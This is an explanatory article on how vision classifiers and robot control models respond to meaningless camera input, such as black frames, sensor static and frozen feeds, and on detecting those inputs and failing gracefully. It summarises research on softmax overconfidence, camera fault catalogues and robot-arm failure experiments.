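# How Vision Systems Should Fail on Meaningless Images: Sensor Noise, Black Frames and Broken Camera Feeds

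## What counts as a meaningless image, and what would graceful failure be?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Factories, hospitals and carmakers connect such programs to cameras, and sometimes a camera or its cable fails and the program receives an image with no meaningful content. Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, gave a small demonstration with VGG19, a neural network trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in a thousand categories. VGG19 labelled a photograph of a ski correctly, but when the photograph was turned upside down, as it would be if the camera were badly mounted, the label changed to "shovel". VGG19 labelled a completely black image "web site" and a pattern of random noise "tennis ball".

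"Shovel" is an ordinary mistake, because the picture still showed a ski and a better network might have recognized it. No network could label the black image correctly, because there is nothing in it to identify. An image is meaningless when neither a person nor a machine could use it to do the system's task. The best a system can do with such an image is to give no label and raise an alarm.

VGG19 is an old network, and two pictures are too few to establish an error rate. But the last step of its calculation forced it to produce a label, and standard classifiers still have that step.

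### Why a classifier has to name something

For each label on its list the network computes a raw score, the logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, gives it in the usual form, for N labels with logits y₁ to y_N:

p(i) = e^(y_i) / (e^(y_1) + e^(y_2) + … + e^(y_N))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. Raising it to the power of a logit makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the scores add up to 1. The classifier returns the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

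In this example, a camera system over a conveyor belt inspects metal nuts and labels each one "sound", "bent" or "scratched". The logits below are invented, and the probabilities are calculated from them.

| Input | Logits (sound, bent, scratched) | Probabilities | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a sound nut | 4, 1, 0 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | "sound", 93.6% |
| Black frame | 1.0, 0.2, −0.5 | 59.8%, 26.9%, 13.3% | "sound", 59.8% |
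| Static | −6, −9, −10 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | "sound", 93.6% |

The logits for the black frame are close together, but the classifier still labels it "sound" with 60% confidence. Its confidence can never drop below one third, because the probabilities of the three labels must add up to 1. The static is a worse failure because it gets the same confidence as the clear photograph, even though its logits are all very low, which could indicate a lack of evidence for any label. This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and −6 exceeds −9 by the same amount as 4 exceeds 1.

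Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, blame this closed list, which forces a network to return a known class. In their example, a network classified a photograph of rocks as a baseball. They also noticed that an image can raise the probability of one label by lowering the logits of the others, since this shrinks the fraction's denominator. They found that confidence is low for only a small fraction of unknown inputs.

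They argued that a developer can add a fourth label, "none of these", for the kinds of junk already collected, but can never collect examples of every unknown object. This objection is weaker for meaningless images, since anyone can produce thousands of black frames and images of static. Whether training on them works has to be tested.

### A dirty lens, a glove and a loose cable

In-distribution images are the kind the builders meant the model to handle, which for the inspection camera means well-lit photographs of nuts on the belt. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images are unrelated to that task. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) defines an image as OOD if it contains no object from any of the model's classes, not even in the background, a rule that a person can apply by eye.

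Suppose oil mist settles on the lens. The nuts look grey and soft, but someone looking at the screen can still tell a bent one from a sound one. This is a corrupted image, and the vision system should still give the right answer for it.

Now suppose a worker's glove falls on the belt. The photograph is sharp and full of information, but none of the three labels is correct for it. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) point out that robustness, meaning correct answers on altered inputs, is impossible here because no known label is correct. The system can still use detection, which means flagging the input so that something else can deal with it.

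Then the cable comes loose and the frame goes black. As with the glove, no label on the list is correct. Adding "glove" to the list would fix the earlier problem, but no added label would fix this one, because the black frame has no true answer. Thomas Boggs of Leidos, a US contractor, suggested a similar distinction in a public comment on a draft by NIST, the US standards institute. He called a clear picture of a bird species that the system never learned a knowledge limit, and a blurry picture of a bird an information limit. A single comment carries little weight, but the terms are useful, and a black frame is an extreme case of an information limit.

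Research papers mostly sort unusual inputs differently. They use "semantic shift" for the appearance of new classes and "covariate shift" for known classes that look different, for example because of lighting or image quality. A black frame fits neither category well, since it shows no class at all. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list hardware faults, such as cameras that produce blurred images, among the causes of covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on a new detector, follows a common convention and counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to classify them. That is sensible for the oil mist, but if the convention were applied to every camera fault, the classifier would have to label a black frame.

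Nobody has a general rule for when a corrupted image becomes meaningless. The line depends on the task as well as the amount of noise. As noise increases in a photograph of a bent, scratched nut, the scratch disappears first, then the bend, then the nut. At some point one can still see the nut but cannot tell whether it is scratched. That image is merely corrupted for a system that counts nuts, but already meaningless for one that looks for scratches. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on medical and industrial images. They describe a continuum from benign corruptions to "task-invalidating artefacts" and acknowledge that the field has no universal boundary along it. They argue that setting an absolute boundary in advance would presuppose a perfect detector.

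Each research group draws its own line. Guille-Escuret and colleagues treated photographs with blur, noise, snow or altered brightness, all at the strongest of five settings, as inputs to detect. They scored the detectors on all the corrupted images, and separately on only those the model had got wrong. Under the second method, a detector isn't penalized for accepting a lucky guess. Anthony and colleagues object to this kind of leniency because a label that is right by coincidence still can't be trusted. The inspection camera example supports their objection. If the system returns "sound" for every black frame, it will be right whenever the unseen nut is sound. In a decent factory nearly every nut is sound, so the system's accuracy with a dead camera could be 99%.

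A working camera can also produce a meaningless image, such as a black frame from an unlit hall. That frame is still informative if the system's task is to report whether the lights are on.

### What it means to fail gracefully

Engineers have long used the term graceful degradation for a system that loses as little performance as possible when parts of it stop working. Dymond applies the idea to vision models, whose performance should drop only slightly as images move away from the training data. That is the right goal for the oil mist, but the loose cable leaves no performance to preserve, so the goal there has to be to fail well.

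A vision system fails gracefully when it detects that its input is unusable, withholds its ordinary answer, signals the fault, and switches to a safer way of operating, called its fallback. Papers on detection often say that the system should "reject" the input without specifying the other steps. Bitterwolf and colleagues write that, depending on the application, rejection can mean asking for human intervention, steering towards a safe state, or making no prediction. Making no prediction may be enough for a photo-sorting program, but it is not enough for a car at speed.

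The opposite is silent failure. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) wrote in *Failing Loudly* that one would hope for well-designed software to "fire off warnings" at unexpected inputs, but that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently". Suppose the camera cable in the factory works loose at two in the morning. If the classifier returns "sound" for every black frame, the gate that diverts bad nuts never opens, and bent nuts go into boxes until the day shift arrives. The log shows no defects for the night. If the classifier returned "bent" instead, the reject bin would fill within minutes and somebody would come to look. Which label the network gives a black frame is an accident, much like "web site" and "tennis ball".

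A system that fails gracefully rejects the first black frames, writes no label to the log, sends the operator a message naming the camera, and either stops the belt or sends the nuts to a bench for inspection by hand. It needs all of these steps. If it withholds the label without alerting the operator, the gate may stay in its default position and let the bent nuts through as before. If it also alerts the operator but has no fallback, bent nuts still go through until the operator arrives.

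Silent failure remains a problem in recent networks. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) reported substantial rates of it in three out of four medical tasks, even with the confidence checks it tested. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) describe deployed vision models that accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors go unnoticed. Both papers deal with wrong labels in general rather than dead cameras, but a confident label on a dead camera's feed can go unnoticed in the same way.

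NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework now under revision, also calls for evidence that a system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". Under a separate set of NIST principles for explainable AI systems, a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and with sufficient confidence in its output. Both conditions are necessary because a system can be confident about input it was not designed for, as with the static in the table above, at 93.6%.

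### The detector and its two kinds of error

The system's OOD detector has to catch the bad frame. It computes a score for each input and rejects any input that scores below a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, but there are many others.

Most detection methods rely on the classifier's own internal values, which limits what they can establish. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a classifier can show only that an input produces unusual internal values or an uncertain prediction. Neither establishes whether the input belongs to the training distribution, and some errors will remain however good the score is. A detector can therefore show at most that a black frame produces an unusual response in the network, not that the frame is empty, and it will miss any meaningless image that produces a normal response.

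Builders usually need only good images to set the threshold. They run a collection of them through the detector and place the threshold so that 95% pass. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this for two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and a newer vision transformer, using confidence as the score, and got a threshold of 38% for both. A black frame labeled with 40% confidence would therefore pass. A 70% threshold for the inspection camera would reject the black frame in the table but accept the static.

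Two error rates describe how well a detector works. Suppose a tester has 1,000 good photographs of nuts and 200 images of random noise. At the usual threshold, the detector rejects 50 of the photographs, a false-rejection rate of 5%, and accepts 30 of the noise images, a false-acceptance rate of 15%. If the tester raises the threshold, the detector might accept only 4 noise images (2%) but reject 120 good photographs (12%). Changing the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so reducing both requires a better score.

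The abbreviation FPR, for false positive rate, refers to different errors in different papers. Papers on OOD detection mostly use it for the false-acceptance rate, because they define a "positive" as an image that the detector accepts as good. Sun and Lampert use it for the rate of false alarms on good images. Anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check which error FPR refers to in each.

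A false-rejection rate of 5% can produce far more false alarms than real ones when meaningless images are rare. Suppose the camera takes 10,000 pictures a day, of which 20 are static from a bad connection. With the rates above, the detector catches 17 of the 20 but also rejects about 499 of the 9,980 good pictures, so only one alarm in thirty is real. Sun and Lampert warn that users who get too many false alarms will ignore the test or switch it off. One remedy is to raise an alarm only after several rejections in a row, which a dead camera will quickly produce. If false rejections were independent, five in a row would occur about once in three million runs of five pictures. On a real belt they are unlikely to be independent, because the oil mist that spoils one picture also spoils the next.

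## How do cameras and connections come to deliver meaningless images?

Depending on the software that handles the feed, a loose cable may give the model a black frame, a green rectangle, a smear of coloured blocks, or a sharp picture of a nut that left the belt ten minutes ago. These images need different checks, so it helps to follow an image from the lens to the model and see what can go wrong.

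In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) went through the front camera of a car part by part, listed the ways each part can fail, and noted whether the result would be an altered image or no image at all. Their list covers the camera but not the cable or anything after it.

### Inside the camera

A glove, mud or ice covering the lens blocks the light. Someone may also tape over the lens on purpose, and Sun and Lampert count deliberate sabotage among the reasons a vision system ends up outside its intended conditions. A jammed shutter or iris can leave the picture anywhere between entirely black and entirely white. Scratches, raindrops and dust usually spoil only part of the picture.

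The sensor behind the lens is a grid of tiny receivers that each measure how much light falls on them. A dead receiver leaves a dark dot, and some sensor faults cause parallel lines across the picture, called banding. Each receiver also has a maximum reading. If the sun or a lamp shines straight into the camera, receivers all over the grid can reach that maximum, and the picture turns white. In the dark, many cameras amplify the weak signal to brighten the picture, which also amplifies the random flicker in the receivers. A covered lens can therefore produce a black frame on one camera and grainy static on another.

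The receivers cannot tell colours apart, so each sits under a red, green or blue filter, and the image processor works out each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours. If the processor skips this step, the picture comes out as a greenish mosaic, because half the filters are green. If the processor stops altogether, the camera sends nothing. Ceccarelli and Secci describe a picture that gets stuck when the processor is halfway through correcting the distortion of a wide-angle lens.

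### Between the camera and the model

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of catalogue to software, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software faults it lists include a crash in the communication interface that halts transmission, lost data packets, and frames that arrive in the wrong order. It lists connectors shaken loose by vibration as a lidar fault, but vibration can loosen a camera's plug too.

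The effect of a lost packet depends on how the software compresses the video. Most compressed video contains a complete picture only at intervals and records what has changed in between. At 25 frames a second, with a complete picture every two seconds, one missing packet can spoil up to 50 frames, because the decoder keeps applying changes to a picture that is already wrong. The spoiled frames show blocks of colour, and smears behind anything that moves. Many decoders hide a gap by copying the missing part from the previous frame, or by repeating that frame if a whole one is missing.

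The decoded picture then stays in a buffer, a reserved piece of memory, until the model reads it. If no picture has arrived, the model may read a buffer full of zeros. These zeros produce black if the software stores red, green and blue values, but a flat green if it stores brightness and two colour differences, as video software often does.

Software can also misread a good picture. If it swaps red and blue, a person can still recognize everything in the image. Reading bytes in the wrong order is worse. Some cameras store each brightness value in two bytes, and swapping them turns 1,023 into 65,283 and 1,024 into 4. Two neighbouring pixels of almost the same grey then become nearly white and nearly black, and a smooth metal surface turns into speckle.

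Finally, the software shrinks the picture to the size the model takes. Suppose the factory camera delivers images 2,016 pixels wide and the model takes images 224 pixels wide, so each block of 9 by 9 pixels becomes one pixel. If the software averages the 81 values in each block, full-range static becomes almost evenly grey, with most values within about 16 of the middle of a 0-to-255 scale. If it keeps only one pixel from each block, the static remains. Averaging can also harm good images, because a scratch two pixels wide keeps less than a quarter of its contrast. Staff may not be able to see a mistake at this stage. For example, if a program rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and then drops everything after the decimal point, the model receives a black picture while the operator's screen looks normal.

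When a camera sends nothing, perhaps because of a broken plug, the software can skip the model's next input, pass on a meaningless black image, or repeat the last good frame, which looks normal. The programmer may have determined which of these happens without considering a lost connection.

The table gives typical durations, judged from the cause rather than measured. A permanent fault lasts until somebody repairs it, an intermittent fault comes and goes, and a transient fault goes away by itself. Possenti and colleagues take these three terms from ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in cars.

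| Fault | Resulting image | Typical duration | Kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | Black, or static if the camera brightens the signal | Until somebody clears the lens | Meaningless |
| Jammed shutter or iris | Too dark or too bright, at worst all black or all white | Permanent | Corrupted; meaningless at the extremes |
| Rain, dust or oil on the lens | Blotched or soft | Transient, or until cleaning | Corrupted; meaningless if the layer is thick |
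| Sun or lamp in the lens | White, in part or all over | Transient | Corrupted in part; meaningless if all white |
| Dead pixels, banding | Dots, parallel lines | Permanent | Corrupted |
| Amplified noise in the dark | Grain over a faint scene | As long as the dark lasts | Corrupted; meaningless once the scene disappears |
| No colour reconstruction | Greenish mosaic | Until restart or repair | Corrupted |
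| Lost packets | Blocks and smears | Transient; intermittent with a bad plug | Corrupted or meaningless, depending on the loss |
| Empty buffer | One flat colour, often black or green | Until the next frame arrives | Meaningless |
| Red and blue swapped | Wrong colours | Until somebody corrects the software | Corrupted |
| Bytes in the wrong order | Speckle, perhaps with outlines | Until somebody corrects the software | Often meaningless |
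| Repeated old frame | Sharp, ordinary picture | Until the feed resumes | Looks normal |

An alarm that goes off only after five rejected frames in a row will detect a covered lens within a second, but it can miss a bad plug that ruins two frames at a time all night.

### Cars with a damaged camera

Ceccarelli and Secci then tested how such images affect a driving system. They wrote software that imitates the failures in 130 variants, and applied each variant to several hundred photographs from KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes from Karlsruhe, Germany. They ran six object detectors on the results, each of which draws boxes around the cars it finds. They scored the boxes by average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the cars and draws few false boxes. On clean photographs, all six scored between 86% and 90%.

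How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much the detectors' scores fell. Stripes or 500 dead pixels lowered each detector's score by at most about four points. Under moderate blur, every detector scored below 60%, even though a person could still see the cars clearly. Removing the colour pushed most of them below 10%, although one lost only three points and another failed to run. These results are dated, because the networks are from 2020 or a few years earlier and none had seen colour changes in training. Newer detectors might cope much better with a grey picture.

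Two of the six detectors used a pair of cameras side by side. Detection collapsed even when the researchers strongly altered the brightness of only one image in the pair, because these detectors work by comparing the two images.

The detector tests left out every failure in which the camera sends no image, and included black only as the darkest end of the brightness scale. Average precision is the wrong score for a black frame because it would be near zero whether the detector drew no boxes or filled the frame with imaginary cars. Either output could be dangerous. Unlike a classifier, which has to name something, an object detector can return an empty list, and a planning program that accepts that list as correct will treat the road as clear.

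Ceccarelli and Secci ran their driving experiment in CARLA, a driving simulator, with an agent that steered using one front camera and a speed reading. To simulate a failure, they altered each camera image before it reached the agent. The agent drove 150 routes with clean images and the same 150 with each of 17 failures. This made 2,700 drives, or about 80 hours of simulated traffic. A drive counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

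The agent crashed four times in 150 drives with clean images, and six times with striped ones. The five worst failures were black images, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. The agent had been trained on blurred and noisy images, but that evidently wasn't enough. Some drives on straight roads succeeded even though the image was black throughout, because the car kept going forward and nothing happened to be in its way. Counting these drives as successes rewards a system that should have stopped, as does the scoring of the inspection camera that labels every black frame "sound" and is right 99% of the time.

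### Why a frozen frame is dangerous

Suppose the feed from the factory camera stops and the software repeats the last frame, which shows a sound nut. The classifier labels it "sound" with 93.6% confidence, and does so again for every nut that passes. An OOD detector that scores one image at a time cannot catch this, because the frame passed when it was new and the same pixels always get the same score. An operator who glances at the screen sees only a nut on a belt. The only thing wrong with the image is that it is old, so a check has to compare frames with one another or look at when they arrived.

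In a system that moves, an old picture can do more harm than a black one. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return movement commands. The models were Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T. Each robot had a scene camera that viewed the workspace and a wrist camera near the gripper. The researchers made one camera fail and left the other working.

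Across 450 simulated attempts per condition, a black image from the scene camera cut the success rate to 29% for π0.5 and 52% for GR00T, while a frozen image cut it to between 6% and 9%. When the wrist camera's image was black, the rates were 13% for π0.5 and 12% for GR00T. When it was frozen, they were at most 4%.

The physical results differed even more. This table shows π0.5's results on one set of tasks, with the wrist camera failing at the start. Each column covers 150 attempts.

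| Outcome, share of attempts | Working camera | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Robot moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Contact force stayed above 100 newtons for five steps or more | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| A joint went over its speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

A frozen camera makes hardly any difference at first, because the picture is still nearly right. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of a robot's movement commands with the direction of those it gives with a working camera, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With a frozen wrist camera, the score was at least 0.99 for the first 20 steps (one second), but around zero between 2.5 and 4 seconds. A black image could change the direction of movement immediately.

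A likely reason is that the robot keeps correcting for something it has already corrected. If the frozen image shows the gripper above a cup, the model lowers the gripper, then receives the same image and lowers it again. The result of one attempted repair fits this explanation. The repair replaced the frozen image's features with an average computed over normal training images, which contained no information about the current scene. For a version of π0.5 without readings of its own arm position, this cut the share of steps with a joint over its speed limit from about 4% to 0.03% when the scene camera froze, so the old content had caused much of the harm. When the scene camera went black instead, the same replacement raised π0.5's success from 23% to 65% with the arm readings restored, but the robot also disturbed other objects twice as often.

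Frozen frames were worse on some measures, but black images caused more drops when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed on an object. With black images, π0.5 dropped the object 4.0% of the time and GR00T 6.7%, compared with 2.0% and 4.0% with frozen ones. The timing of the failure also mattered a great deal. π0.5 still finished 69% of attempts when the wrist camera froze after it had hold of the object.

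Most of these results come from a simulator, with one trained model per condition. On a real arm putting a block in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with a black scene camera, five with a frozen scene camera, and none when the wrist camera was black or frozen. Ten trials per condition is a small sample, but the order matches the simulation. When a picture froze, the simulated arm moved closer to its joint limits, but the real arm did not do so consistently.

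### Robots that lose a camera halfway

A third option is to tell the model that the picture is missing. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* with MAIL-Bench, a set of 900 simulated kitchen scenes. They first let each model try every scene with working cameras. They then repeated the scenes it had solved, cutting off the wrist camera, the wider-view cameras or all of them after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the model had originally needed. The software marked the lost cameras as absent instead of sending black or frozen images.

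Even when a signal correctly reported the lost cameras, models that had not been trained to use it lost most of their successes. On pick-and-place tasks, GR00T kept on average 16% of its successes after losing the wrist camera at the 30% mark, and 34% at the 60% mark. π0.5 kept 6% after losing the wrist camera at the 30% mark, and 24% after losing the other two cameras instead. Neither model kept any successes when all cameras were lost at the 30% mark. On tasks with small appliances, GR00T kept 11% of its successes without any camera, but it had solved only 29% of those scenes to begin with.

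Jiang and colleagues then trained the models on examples with missing cameras and gave them predicted images in place of the lost view. The software permanently stopped supplying these images as soon as its checks failed. With these changes, GR00T kept 42% of its pick-and-place successes when it lost the wrist camera early, 62% when it lost the wider view early, and 5% when it had no camera left. However, π0.5 did slightly worse than before when it lost the wrist camera early.

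### How often do these faults occur?

None of these experiments can show how often faults occur, because the researchers caused the faults themselves. The method Ceccarelli and Secci used for their catalogue normally ranks each failure by probability and severity, but they had to leave the ranking out because they had no reference data to support credible ratings. Six years later, Possenti and colleagues observed that public driving data sets for bad conditions still cover mainly bad weather, with few hardware or software faults. Their toolkit can inject 41 kinds of camera fault, in bursts and at four strengths, which helps with testing a detector but not with estimating how often it will encounter faults in use.

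Whether the operator can trust an alarm depends on how often meaningless images occur. When the bad connection produced 20 static images a day, the inspection camera's detector was right in about one alarm in 30. With two a day, it would be right in about one in 300.

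## What does an image classifier do with noise or a black frame?

A simple confidence threshold catches static or a black frame only if the classifier gives its label low confidence. Findings on whether it does seem to conflict. Some researchers found that networks become more confident as inputs move away from the training data, while others found that the outputs drift towards a low-confidence average.

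### Confident labels for random noise

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then showed it random noise. The network classified Gaussian noise, whose pixel values are drawn from a bell curve, as a digit with a mean confidence of 91%. For uniform noise, in which every pixel value is equally likely, the mean was 83%. The mean for real digits that the network misread was 86%, lower than for Gaussian noise.

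They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns a modest gap between logits into a large gap between probabilities. If nine of ten logits are equal and the tenth is 4.5 higher, the tenth label gets a probability of 91%.

But the network was usually even more confident about real digits. It gave a randomly chosen digit higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time for Gaussian noise and 99% of the time for uniform noise. A confidence of 91% is therefore less of a problem than it sounds, because a system can use a threshold above it.

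### Why confidence can grow with distance

A theorem gives reason to expect ReLU networks to be highly confident on images far from their training data. Each layer of such a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying the pixel values of almost any image by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 100% as one likes.

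For each image, ReLU sets some of the network's internal numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The network applies the same linear formula to all images that produce zeros in the same places, computing each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of all possible images into a finite number of regions, with one linear formula in each.

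Multiplying every pixel value of an image by a growing factor moves the image along a straight line, or ray, away from zero. The regions have no dents, so a ray that leaves a region can't come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one it never leaves. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class pulls ahead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to the distance. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the confidence approaches 100%.

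With two classes, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−lead)). If the lead is 0.5 times the distance, the confidence is 62% at distance 1, 92% at distance 5 and 99.3% at distance 10, even though the image does not resemble either class more as the distance grows.

The theorem allows convolutional and residual layers, and both common kinds of pooling. It requires that no region gives two classes exactly the same weights for every pixel, and Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that normal training would produce such a tie. The theorem does not cover networks with other activation functions, so it can't strictly account for the 91% from Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network, which used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

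Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to reduce confidence, only delays the effect. With a divisor of 10, the example reaches 99.3% at distance 100 instead of 10. Softmax alone does not cause the effect, because Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an image by its closeness to the training examples, spreads its probabilities almost evenly across the classes when the image is far from all the training examples.

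### What happens within the range of real pixels

A camera cannot send a pixel ten times brighter than white. Image software typically scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, while the theorem needs them to grow without limit, so Hein and colleagues concede that it does not directly apply to images. It has nothing to offer on a black frame stored as zeros, because zero times any factor is still zero and the frame never moves. (Many programs first subtract the average colour of the training photographs. The frame that stays put is then a flat one in that colour.)

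The behaviour on real image inputs therefore has to be measured. Hein and colleagues took uniform noise and multiplied its brightness until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of these inputs were no longer valid images, so the researchers also cut the values back to the permitted range. Each of the four networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

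At a factor of 8.1, about two thirds of the pixels are pure white and the rest are coloured specks. An overexposed, noisy camera might send something similar. But the researchers chose the brightness to raise the classifier's confidence, so 98.7% is not the rate to expect from a random fault.

They also tested noise without tuning it to the network. Half of these images were training pictures with their pixels shuffled, and half were uniform noise. They blurred all of the images and then stretched them back to full contrast. The table compares the mean confidence on these images with the earlier results for Gaussian noise. The last column gives the confidence of a network that divides its probability equally among the classes.

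| Training images | Gaussian noise (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Blurred noise (Hein and colleagues) | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 91% | 46.3% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 77% | 82.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 77% | 61.4% | 1% |

The two digit networks are 45 points apart. They differed in both design and the noise they received, so it is unclear which mattered more. At the usual threshold, the digit network of Hein and colleagues accepted almost none of the blurred noise, but the CIFAR-10 network accepted 82% of it and the CIFAR-100 network 93%. All of these networks are small and old, and Hein and colleagues lowered the confidence on noise by changing the training. Still, the high figures come from valid images, so the pixel limit did not protect the networks.

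### Drifting towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, disputed the common belief that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. They compared each network's output with the best constant guess, the single output that would give the lowest average training error if the network had to ignore its input. A classifier's training error is normally the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The best constant guess then gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training set, so each of ten equally common labels gets 10%.

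They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on altered or unfamiliar versions of the same material. For example, a network trained on photographs had to classify sketches of the same objects, and a network that estimated age from a face received blurred faces. To measure how strange each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. A score of 0.5 meant the two were indistinguishable, and 1 meant perfect separation. For the classification networks, they used KL divergence to measure how far the output was from the constant guess. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities match.

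The outputs came closer to the constant guess as the test sets got stranger. This held for both classifiers and networks that predict numbers. It also appeared in simple demonstrations where the researchers gradually rotated handwritten sixes or added noise to photographs of cars.

Their explanation is that training makes each layer's weights respond strongly to the patterns that training images produce. An unfamiliar image produces other patterns, which get a weaker response, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The biases don't depend on the image and stay the same size. By the last layers the biases dominate, and the output is close to what the network would produce with no signal at all.

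Kang and colleagues tested each part of this. As they increased the rotation or noise, the weighted signal in the later layers shrank, and less of it lay in the directions to which the weights respond most. When they set the signal in one of the last layers to zero, so that only the biases affected the output, the output closely matched the constant guess. They found the same trends in the signal in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in small networks with and without normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values.

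The way networks learn gives a reason to expect the biases to encode the constant guess. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports that networks learn the average of the correct answers early in training, before they learn to tell inputs apart, and that the bias terms drive this.

The main experiments behind the reversion finding used no black frames or pure static, and nearly all their test images still had recognizable content. Applying the result to a dead camera means assuming that the trend continues beyond the data.

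Kang and colleagues also found an exception with noise. When they scattered random extreme pixels over faces, the age network's output moved away from the constant guess, its internal signal grew, and its age estimates rose. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Similarly, a network that detects scratches on metal might find many in static. A black frame has no texture to misread, so the network may be more likely to revert to the constant guess, but this is speculation.

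### Can both findings be right?

The same network can show both behaviours, because reversion concerns the small lead that an unfamiliar pattern produces at normal brightness, and the theorem concerns what happens as that lead grows without limit. Suppose a two-class network produces a lead of 5 for a clear photograph, which gives 99.3% confidence, and a lead of only 0.5 for static of the same brightness, which gives 62%. The output for static is closer to an even split, as Kang and colleagues would expect. If the static is then made ten times brighter and the lead grows in proportion, the lead returns to 5 and confidence to 99.3%, consistent with the theorem.

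The measured confidences do not support a strong version of reversion, even though it seems the more relevant finding for a real camera, which stays within the normal range. With ten equally common classes, full reversion would give 10% confidence, but the ten-class networks in the table gave noise between 46% and 91%. Either the outputs revert only partway, or pure noise behaves differently from a noisy photograph.

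The remaining disagreement is about degree. Kang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel in support, since both groups found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. That tendency is enough to build a useful detector, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will be unsure about a particular kind of static.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, reconcile the findings differently, by attributing them to different networks. They say unbounded growth is limited to networks that predict unrestricted numbers and have no normalization layers. They expect reversion where the input has many dimensions, normalization limits the size of the internal numbers, and softmax keeps the output between 0 and 1. For a classifier, normalization is a more promising reason to expect reversion than softmax, because softmax still allows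 confidence near 100%, which is the failure in question.

### Newer networks

Many current vision models are transformers, which cut an image into small patches and process them together. The ReLU theorem does not cover transformers, and the evidence for reversion barely covers them, because the only transformer in Kang and colleagues' main experiments was applied to the Amazon reviews, which are text rather than images.

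Transformers contain layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a layer's numbers to a fixed average and spread. Making all the numbers that enter this step ten times larger leaves the result practically unchanged, which removes the multiplication that the theorem relies on. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network within a fixed limit, however far the input lies from the training data. They also showed that without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. Small real networks behaved as the proofs predicted.

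The proof covers networks trained with squared error to predict a number, so it does not directly apply to classifiers. Even a limit on the logits would not guarantee low confidence. In the two-class example, confidence could still reach 99.3% if the lead were capped at 5.

Transformers also tend to use GELU instead of ReLU, but GELU alone offers no protection. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce a parabola between −3 and 3, then gave them inputs far outside that range. In 14 of the 15, the output kept growing in both directions. These networks took a single number as input and had no normalization, so they differ greatly from an image classifier.

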